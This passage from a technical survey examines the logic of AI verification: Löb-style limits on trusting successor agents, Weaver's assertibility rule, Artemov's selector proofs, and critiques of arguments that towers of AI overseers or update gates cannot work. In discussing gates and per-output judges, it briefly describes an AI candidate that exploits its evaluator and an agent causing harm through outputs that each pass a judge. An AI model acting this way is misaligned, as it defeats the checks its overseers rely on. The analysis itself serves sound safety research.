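2. If n is such a code, S is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including A(n).
3. So for every n, S proves A(n).

But "for every n, A(n)" is Con(S), which S does not prove if it is consistent. The argument also holds if S is inconsistent, so it does not rule that case out.

In the other case, M proves "A is true, or S proves A" but cannot prove either part, although either one would permit the action.

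M also cannot safely delete every mention of provability from what it has proved. PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves" from both parts of the quoted sentence leaves "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is false.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver adds a predicate for sentences that are assertible, meaning that they have a perfect rational justification. Its axioms include the following:

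- If A, then A is assertible.
- If A and "A implies B" are assertible, so is B.
- If A(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.

The axioms do not include "if A is assertible, then A". That principle would imply that every justification is sound, including those that rely on the principle itself, and the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" would then lead to a contradiction. For a similar reason, the system does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

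A further axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. The system can then prove that each line of any of its proofs is assertible, and so that all its theorems are. It also proves, by the three-step argument above, that it can prove "n is not the code of a contradiction" for every n. Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and so is the general claim that the system is consistent. This does not violate Gödel's theorem, because the system cannot infer that it is consistent from the assertibility of its consistency.

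Weaver then changes M's rule so that if A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. M can now act on its assistant's report without seeing the proof. If M proves that S proves A(n) for every n, then "A(n) holds for every n" is assertible. If M proves "A is true, or S proves A", then A is assertible in either case.

The new rule is safe if S is sound. Weaver proves that the extended system then never proves a false sentence of arithmetic and never proves that such a sentence is assertible. It is not enough for S to be consistent, because the axioms would also hold if every sentence were assertible. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but its extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other sentence is then assertible too, so M could raise the barriers in front of a train. The system's proof that its theorems are assertible therefore doesn't show that M is safe, and M's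 designers need separate grounds for believing that S is sound.

The rule covers an assistant that only proves theorems. For a successor that acts, Weaver sketches a solution that uses levels of assertibility. "It is assertible that it is assertible that the barriers are safe", for example, has two levels. Agent M1 may act if it proves that the goal will be assertible with κ1 levels. M2 needs κ2 levels and M3 needs κ3, with each agent needing one level fewer than the agent before it. When M1 approves M2, relying on M2's proof adds one level to M2's κ2, which gives the κ1 levels that M1 needs.

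All the agents can use the same theory. But no ordinary numbers can serve as κ1, κ2 and so on in an endless chain, because they would have to keep decreasing forever. Weaver describes the system as nonstandard, suggests thinking of κ1 as an unspecified very large number, and assumes without proof that the earlier theorems carry over. He also doubts that the problem has a standard solution as posed.

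### One sentence or an endless series

The three-step argument is also central to Sergei Artemov's work on consistency. Let C(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in PA". Con(PA) is the single sentence "for every n, C(n)". In the November 2026 survey *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov argues that the consistency of PA is properly understood as the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, and that PA can prove this series.

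The argument against using Con(PA) to express PA's consistency relies on non-standard models, which contain extra, infinitely large numbers. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), it is false in some model of PA. In that model, an extra number satisfies the formula for "x is the code of a proof of a contradiction" but does not encode any real, finite proof. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, concludes that Con(PA) is a stronger statement than PA's consistency, and that Gödel's theorem therefore does not show that PA cannot prove its own consistency.

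Proving a series of sentences requires more than a proof of each one. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, defines a selector proof as a program, the selector, that takes any n and writes out a proof of the nth sentence, together with a single proof that the selector always succeeds. Artemov says mathematicians already reason this way. To show in arithmetic that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a method for computing its coefficients and a proof of the resulting identity that works for any pair.

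The selector for consistency uses truth definitions for formulas of limited complexity, as Pudlák did for proofs of limited length. Given a PA proof D, it finds a bound k on the complexity of D's formulas and writes a formula Tr_k that defines truth up to that complexity. It then proves in PA that every line of D satisfies Tr_k and that 0 = 1 does not, so 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

PA can prove that this program works for every D, but it cannot turn the results into a proof of Con(PA), because k depends on D and no single truth definition covers every case. Grobner (2026) extends the method to ZF in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. For ZF, the selector picks out the finitely many axioms that D uses and relies on a proof in ZF that those axioms are consistent. Grobner points out that the technical core was implicit in Pudlák's 1986 work.

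Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that if one finite set of PA's axioms is enough for every proof the selector produces, then PA also proves the general sentence by an ordinary proof. Gödel's theorem therefore rules out a selector proof of PA's consistency that stays within a finite part of PA. Artemov's selector avoids this by using induction for more and more complex formulas. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, argues that mathematicians use such reasoning but that discussions of whether consistency is provable have left it out.

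Selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. If PA has a selector proof of a series of sentences, PA already proves each sentence in the series, and the selector proof does not establish the general sentence. For example, PA has a selector proof that the player always wins the hydra game, but it does not prove the single sentence covering every hydra.

### The dispute over what counts as consistency

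Artemov's first version of the argument, in 2019, led to a debate on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. The mathematician Timothy Chow (2019) objected in *Forward* that the argument from non-standard models would disqualify almost any formal statement about numbers. Chow's example was "no three integers have cubes that add up to 42", which was then an open question. If this were true but unprovable in PA, some model would contain extra integers whose cubes add up to 42, but that would be a poor reason to deny that the sentence is about the integers.

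The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck (2019), in *Forward*, similarly pointed out that Con(PA), read as a statement about the ordinary numbers, is true exactly when PA is consistent. Non-standard models help to determine whether PA can prove the sentence, but not what it means. The Paris–Harrington principle also fails in some models of PA, yet it is still a statement about ordinary numbers. These objections persuasively undermine the reason for thinking that Con(PA) misrepresents consistency, but they leave Artemov's selector proof intact.

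Heck also argued that the alternative is too weak. Even the weak theory IΣ1 proves, of any theory T containing basic arithmetic, that for every n, T proves "n is not a proof of a contradiction in T". This holds even if T is inconsistent, such as PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that Heck had misunderstood the proposal. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, answered that Artemov's proof was just an informal proof of the same statement.

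In later papers, Artemov tries to distinguish genuine selectors from fake ones. A selector could check whether D ends in 0 = 1 and, if it does, use that contradiction to "prove" that D contains no contradiction. PA can verify that this selector always succeeds, but Artemov calls a proof obtained from the contradiction fake. He requires a genuine selector to come from an informal argument that explains why D cannot contain a contradiction. *Provability of Consistency* adds that the usual approach needs a similar judgment, because logicians reject contrived consistency formulas that PA can prove.

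The formal part of the proof does not depend on this distinction. Artemov notes that the construction with truth definitions works for every theory that contains PA, including PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1. Suppose D consists of that axiom alone. The theory proves both that 0 = 1 satisfies Tr_k, because 0 = 1 is an axiom, and that it does not. From this contradiction it derives that 0 = 1 is not a line of D. The selector therefore still succeeds, and the theory proves that it does.

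The informal argument fails in this example, since nobody believes that 0 = 1. Artemov accepts that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the theory. People who accept PA's axioms can follow the argument for any particular D without further assumptions, but the argument gives no evidence to someone who doubts them.

### Selector proofs in a chain

*Provability of Consistency* presents selector proofs as removing a perceived logical obstacle to self-verifying AI. Suppose T0 and T1 both reason in PA, and T1 reports that it has proved the barriers safe but does not send the proof. T0 knows that some number encodes the proof, but not which one, so it cannot run the selector on that number. T0 can prove that, whatever the number is, PA proves that the number does not encode a proof of a contradiction. But T0 would have to assume that what PA proves is true to conclude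 that the number does not encode such a proof.

Even that would not settle whether the barriers still hold. Löb's theorem prevents T0 from relying on T1's unseen proof, and selector proofs cannot change this because they add no theorems to PA.

If T1 sends its proof, T0 can run the selector to obtain a second proof, which shows that the first does not end in a contradiction. But T0 doesn't need the selector, because it can check the first proof line by line and conclude directly that the barriers are safe. Grobner also notes that selector proofs provide no general way to get from "T proves A" to A.

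Weaver's rule would let T0 act, because the rule allows action based on statements of the form "for every n, PA proves C(n)". The permission would then come from the rule, and the designers would need to believe that PA is sound before adopting the rule.

Selector proofs can be more useful to people examining the chain from outside. Gadsby shows that PA has a selector proof of a theory's consistency exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, so is that theory", a result Aleksandar Ignjatović first noted. This is a relative guarantee, like the fidelity proofs in Milawa. Exact copies can give it to one another forever, even in a circle, without losing strength.

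Suppose the engineers know that T0 is consistent, and T0 has a selector proof of T1's consistency. If T1 had a contradiction with code n, they could run the selector on n and check its output in finitely many steps. Either the output would not be a valid proof, contradicting T0's proof that the selector always succeeds, or it would be a proof in T0 that n does not code a contradiction in T1, which T0 can refute. Either case would make T0 inconsistent, so T1 must be consistent. The engineers can repeat the argument for T2 and then rely on T2's proof that the barriers are never up while a train passes. If the verifiers are exact copies, none of them can complete this argument alone, because it assumes that their shared theory is consistent.

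These certificates do not cover every upgrade. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). If it had one, PA would prove that if PA is consistent, so is PA + Con(PA). The stronger theory would then prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's theorem. PA does have selector proofs for some theories stronger than itself, such as PA plus the weakened form of Con(PA) that also has short certificates. Gadsby shows that a second selector, which writes proofs that the first selector's outputs are valid, adds nothing.

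Artemov also claims that selector proofs eliminate "reflection towers", in which each theory needs a stronger one to establish its consistency. This may be true for someone who already accepts PA's axioms and only wants an argument that PA is consistent. But the axioms in a tower also let verifiers draw new conclusions. A verifier that reasons in PA + Con(PA) and learns that PA has proved the barriers safe can conclude that they are safe without seeing the proof. A verifier with only PA and a selector proof cannot draw that conclusion, so a laboratory that wants its verifiers to rely on unseen proofs still has to add the axiom or change the rule for acting.

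## Arguments that towers of AI overseers cannot work, 2016–2026

Every chain of verifiers described so far starts with one that people trust for reasons outside the chain. Some writers conclude that no stack of AI overseers, however tall, can provide a guarantee. They argue this from the fact that any verifier can make mistakes or, more recently, from theorems about questions that no algorithm can decide.

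### The regress of verifiers

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that we can trust a proof only as much as we trust the verifier that checked it. That verifier may have faults, so a second must check it, a third must check the second, and so on without end. In practice the chain stops, usually at a single person whose reasoning nobody can verify. A verifier that checks itself does not end the regress, because a fault could make it wrongly report that it is correct.

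Yampolskiy accepts that more checking makes an error less likely, but holds that it can never make correctness certain. He concludes that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe", because an AI system can serve as a verifier and no verifier can be fully verified.

This regress, like a sceptic's endless demand for further proofs, does not depend on Gödel's theorem. It also applies to every calculation people rely on, including those for the strength of a bridge. Engineers still build bridges because they can make the chance of a serious error small. The regress rules out certainty about AI systems, but it gives no reason to think the remaining risk must be large. Yampolskiy also writes that probabilistic methods should give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

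### The supervisory tower

A stronger version of the argument, based on computability theory, appeared in June 2026. It concerns a supervisory tower, a sequence of systems in which M0 is the AI system that people want to control, M1 checks that M0 has some safety property P, M2 checks M1, and so on. The argument is aimed at scalable oversight, the research programme that uses AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems.

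The argument relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on a program's outputs, not on how its code is written. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

To see why, suppose that a program that never answers lacks P, and that some program Q has it. Given any program M, we can build a program N that first runs M and then, if M halts, behaves like Q. N has P exactly when M halts, because N never answers if M runs forever. An algorithm that decided P would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If the program that never answers has P instead, the same argument works with a program Q that lacks it.

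The tower argument applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. Let an upgrade rule be an algorithm that turns any program into its next version, and suppose it meets three conditions:

- If two programs always give the same outputs, so do their next versions.
- A program that never answers lacks P, and so does its next version.
- At least one program has P but loses it in the upgrade.

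Say that P's status persists for a program if the program and its next version both have P or both lack it. By the first condition, persistence depends only on a program's outputs. The status persists for a program that never answers, but not for the program in the third condition. Rice's theorem therefore applies, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether P's status persists.

The conclusion about towers follows in three parts.

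1. Every supervisor in the tower can run any program and modifies itself by a rule of this kind. No algorithm can therefore decide whether its supervision will stay correct after its next modification.
2. Adding another supervisor on top does not help, because the new supervisor also modifies itself and the same theorem applies to it.
3. In a finite tower, nobody has certified that the top supervisor will stay correct, and every certificate below depends on it. An infinite tower has no top, but the theorem applies at every level. Neither kind of tower gives an unconditional guarantee about M0.

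### Undecidable classes and unprovable cases

The theorem about persistence is correct, but it concerns the class of all programs, and the first part of the argument misapplies it to the particular supervisors in the tower. Whether M1 will stay correct after its next upgrade is a single yes-or-no question. Some algorithm answers it correctly, since one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no". The difficulty is finding a proof of the right answer, and the theorem does not show that no such proof exists for M1.

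Because persistence is undecidable, every sound theory leaves some cases without a proof either way. If a sound theory settled every case, a search through its proofs would decide persistence. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would mean proving the conjecture, which is still an open problem. Few laboratories, however, would design a supervisor whose safety depended on that conjecture.

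A system can keep changing and still have a permanent certificate. For example, a railway controller might receive the number of each approaching train and answer with how many seconds the barriers should stay down. It has property P if every answer is at least 60. Each upgrade adds 2 to every even answer and replaces every odd answer with 0.

This rule meets all three conditions. For instance, a controller that always answers 61 has P, but its next version always answers 0. No algorithm can decide whether P persists, even for controllers already known to have P. For example, a controller could answer 60 to train number n unless some program M halts within n steps, in which case it answers 61. This controller keeps P after the upgrade exactly when M never halts.

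Suppose a controller that always answers 60 is upgraded to one that always answers 62, then 64, and so on. Peano arithmetic proves by induction that every version has property P. The controller's behaviour changes at every upgrade, so it is a counterexample to the claim, made by proponents of the tower argument, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a permanent certificate.

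Proponents also claim that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to have P will keep it. The claim holds for the railway rule but does not follow from the theorem. In one example offered in support of the theorem, P means answering every request, and the upgrade produces a version that answers no request except possibly request 0. Every program that has P therefore loses it, so an algorithm that always predicts the loss is always right.

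The second part of the argument fails for the same reason as the first. A new supervisor is another particular system, which may or may not have a proof of correctness. Milawa, for example, has one, even though it can replace its own proof checker. A laboratory could also use a top supervisor that does not modify itself, and the theorem about upgrades would not apply to it.

The third part is right that a finite tower has a top and that trust in the top has to come from outside the tower. Gödel's theorem and Yampolskiy's regress lead to the same conclusion. But a guarantee that depends on the axioms of arithmetic and a few hundred lines of code is much stronger than no guarantee.

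*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also moves from results about classes of systems to a claim about particular ones. It uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. However, being able to run any program does not make a system's behaviour unpredictable. An ordinary computer can run any program, and engineers can still prove what it does when it runs a simple railway controller.

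### Must a supervisor match what it supervises?

A premise of the tower argument is that every adequate supervisor is as expressive as the system below it, on the grounds that a weaker one can examine only a limited part of that system's behaviour. That limit applies to a supervisor that tests the system on a finite list of inputs, but a supervisor can instead check a proof that the system supplies. The proof that the railway controller always answers with an even number of at least 60 covers infinitely many trains, and a simple checker can verify it without running the controller.

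A supervisor of this kind has to reject some safe systems. Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and admits it only on evidence that a computer can check in finite time. If a program breaks the rule "never open the safe", a finite run can show it opening the safe. But no method of checking evidence admits every program that obeys the rule and none that breaks it.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a given checker fails to accept. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the checker never accepts an unsafe program, no such evidence exists, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe. It is safe because the checker cannot accept any evidence of its safety, much as Gödel's sentence is true because the system it refers to cannot prove it. In tests on four simple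 checkers, the programs were only about 940 characters longer than the checkers.

A laboratory may lose little by rejecting such programs. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and excludes every unsafe one. Pérez-Acle gives eBPF as a working example. eBPF lets users add small programs to the core of an operating system, and its verifier rejects any program it cannot prove safe.

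How much a cautious checker rejects depends on the programs. Pérez-Acle's methods proved that 98.2 per cent of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language were safe. In another experiment, on complete models of tiny machines, a very crude rule accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but 47.3 per cent of those with five. Neither experiment tested anything resembling an AI agent, so the figures cannot be used to predict how many useful agents a proof checker would reject.

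The tower argument's assumption is nearly true for a supervisor that must judge every program correctly. If the programs can use up to m bits of memory, the supervisor must use more than roughly m bits. Otherwise, a program could run the supervisor on its own code and then do the opposite of what the supervisor predicted. Similarly, a supervisor that always predicts correctly whether a program will open the safe within T steps must, in the worst case, take about as long as running the program for T steps. But a supervisor that may answer "not proved" can be much smaller and faster than the programs it checks.

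### Gates that judge improvements

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm for screening updates to an AI agent can always reach a decision, accept every real improvement, and reject every other update. This holds even under a simple scoring rule, where a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise.

Suppose the current program scores 0. A candidate replacement runs the gate on itself. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has accepted something that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

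Moser and colleagues show that two natural ways to avoid this result also fail. The first is to require only that the gate find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. This fails because the list can contain a candidate that scores 1 only if the gate does not choose it, while every other proposal scores 0. Letting the gate toss coins and err at most a third of the time on each input doesn't help either, because an ordinary algorithm could do the same job by working through all possible tosses and taking the majority answer.

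Moser and colleagues provide a version of their main theorems for the proof checker Lean, so any doubts concern what the theorems mean for real AI systems. They interpret the self-referential candidate as a model of an AI system that learns to exploit its evaluator. This is reasonable for a system that can predict the evaluator's decisions, but the theorems do not establish how often real systems will learn to exploit their evaluators. Moser and colleagues say that useful gates may exist in restricted settings. For example, a gate that requires a proof of improvement never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound, though it fails to accept infinitely many good ones.

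They also note that the theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person. This leaves open whether people would judge better, as did the earlier argument from ordinal notations to human judgment.

If the gate only has to compare how a fixed number of candidates perform within a time limit, it can run them all. The self-referential candidate then fails, because running the gate takes longer than the time limit. But this bounded guarantee can be misleading over many updates.

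Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for the benchmark's time limit, so its benchmark score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the benchmark score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen to 5. The gate's check of the benchmark score was correct every time, but the designers cared about the number of tasks the agent could solve. If each update instead came with a proof that this number had risen, the guarantee would hold across the whole chain.

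*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) replaces perfect judgment with two conditions on a long series of updates. The probabilities of accepting a harmful update must have a finite sum, so that risk does not keep accumulating, and the probabilities of accepting a beneficial update must have an infinite sum, so that improvement does not stop. If its software and hardware work correctly, a gate that requires proofs from true axioms has zero probability of accepting a harmful update and so meets the first condition. It meets the second only if the system keeps finding improvements it can prove.

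### Limits for growing models

In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) considers a series of AI models in which each can do everything the earlier ones could. Let U(n) be the probability that model n can solve a task drawn from a fixed distribution. Majumdar proves that the gains U(n + 1) − U(n) tend to zero. U(n) never falls and cannot exceed 1, so the gains add up to at most 1. For example, at most nine updates can each add more than ten percentage points.

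This proof uses no theorems from logic, and the result would hold for any quantity that never falls and has a ceiling. The result also allows the models to come arbitrarily close to solving every task, and it does not predict when progress will slow. Majumdar interprets it as a constraint on long-run growth, but this interpretation assumes that the distribution of tasks stays fixed, and more capable models may lead people to set harder tasks.

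Majumdar then turns to the theories in which the models reason. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser strengthened Gödel's first incompleteness theorem by showing that for every consistent theory there is some sentence it can neither prove nor refute. So the model's theory has such a sentence at every stage. To conclude that the model cannot solve the corresponding task, one must also assume that it decides whether such a sentence is true only by proof in that theory.

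The unsettled sentence can change from one stage to the next. PA does not settle Con(PA), for example, but the next theory may have it as an axiom. If a program can list all the theories in the series, Rosser's theorem applies to their union and gives a sentence that no stage settles. Without such a program, every sentence may eventually be settled, as happens when stage n consists of PA plus the first n true sentences of arithmetic in some ordering.

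Majumdar also applies Löb's theorem. The theorem limits how far each model's theory can certify itself, but it does not prevent a later model with a stronger theory from certifying an earlier one.

### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend building a guarantee of acceptable outputs into an AI system's design instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished system. They assume that a program called a judge can decide whether any given output is acceptable. Even then, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs would pass. But engineers can start with components that they have proved acceptable and combine them in ways that preserve this property, which yields infinitely many systems with the guarantee.

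They also recommend requiring every system to halt. If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a program can test all 2^L inputs, so the question is decidable. But this testing is impractical even for 300-bit inputs, which hold only about 37 characters of text, because there are about 2 × 10^90 of them.

The fixed input length is essential. Suppose a system takes any number n as input, runs some program M for n steps, and gives an unacceptable output if M has halted by then. The system halts on every input, but deciding whether all its outputs are acceptable would solve the halting problem for M.

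Melo and colleagues describe a regress in which checking one computer requires a much larger computer, checking that one requires a larger one still, and so on. But exhaustive checking is limited mainly by time rather than memory. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, and a checker can simulate it on a given input and count up to 2^m steps using only about twice as much memory. Counting that far would take far too long even if the computer being checked were small. A proof about the computer's design may avoid the exhaustive search.

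Proponents of the tower argument reply that the difficulty remains even if all the machines are finite. They cite Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can decide which logical sentences are true in every finite structure, and conclude that nobody can certify safety across all finite hardware and environments. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, only rules out an algorithm that works for every case. Many particular sentences have short proofs that cover every finite structure, and a safety claim about a carefully designed system could be such a sentence.

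*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that certifying an AI system for open-ended use is generally infeasible, but accepts that narrower problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. The undecidability theorems support the claim that no general method exists. Whether a particular system can feasibly be certified depends on its design and on how precisely people can state what it must do.

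For a system that always halts, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter that needs no proof about the system. A judge examines each output before release and replaces any unacceptable one with a default it has already approved. Every released output therefore passes the judge, but someone still has to write a judge that captures what people want. Their earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), points out a further gap when an agent calls a language model in a loop. The judge assesses one output at a time, so the agent could cause harm through a series of outputs that each pass. To rule this out, the engineers would need a certificate for the whole loop.
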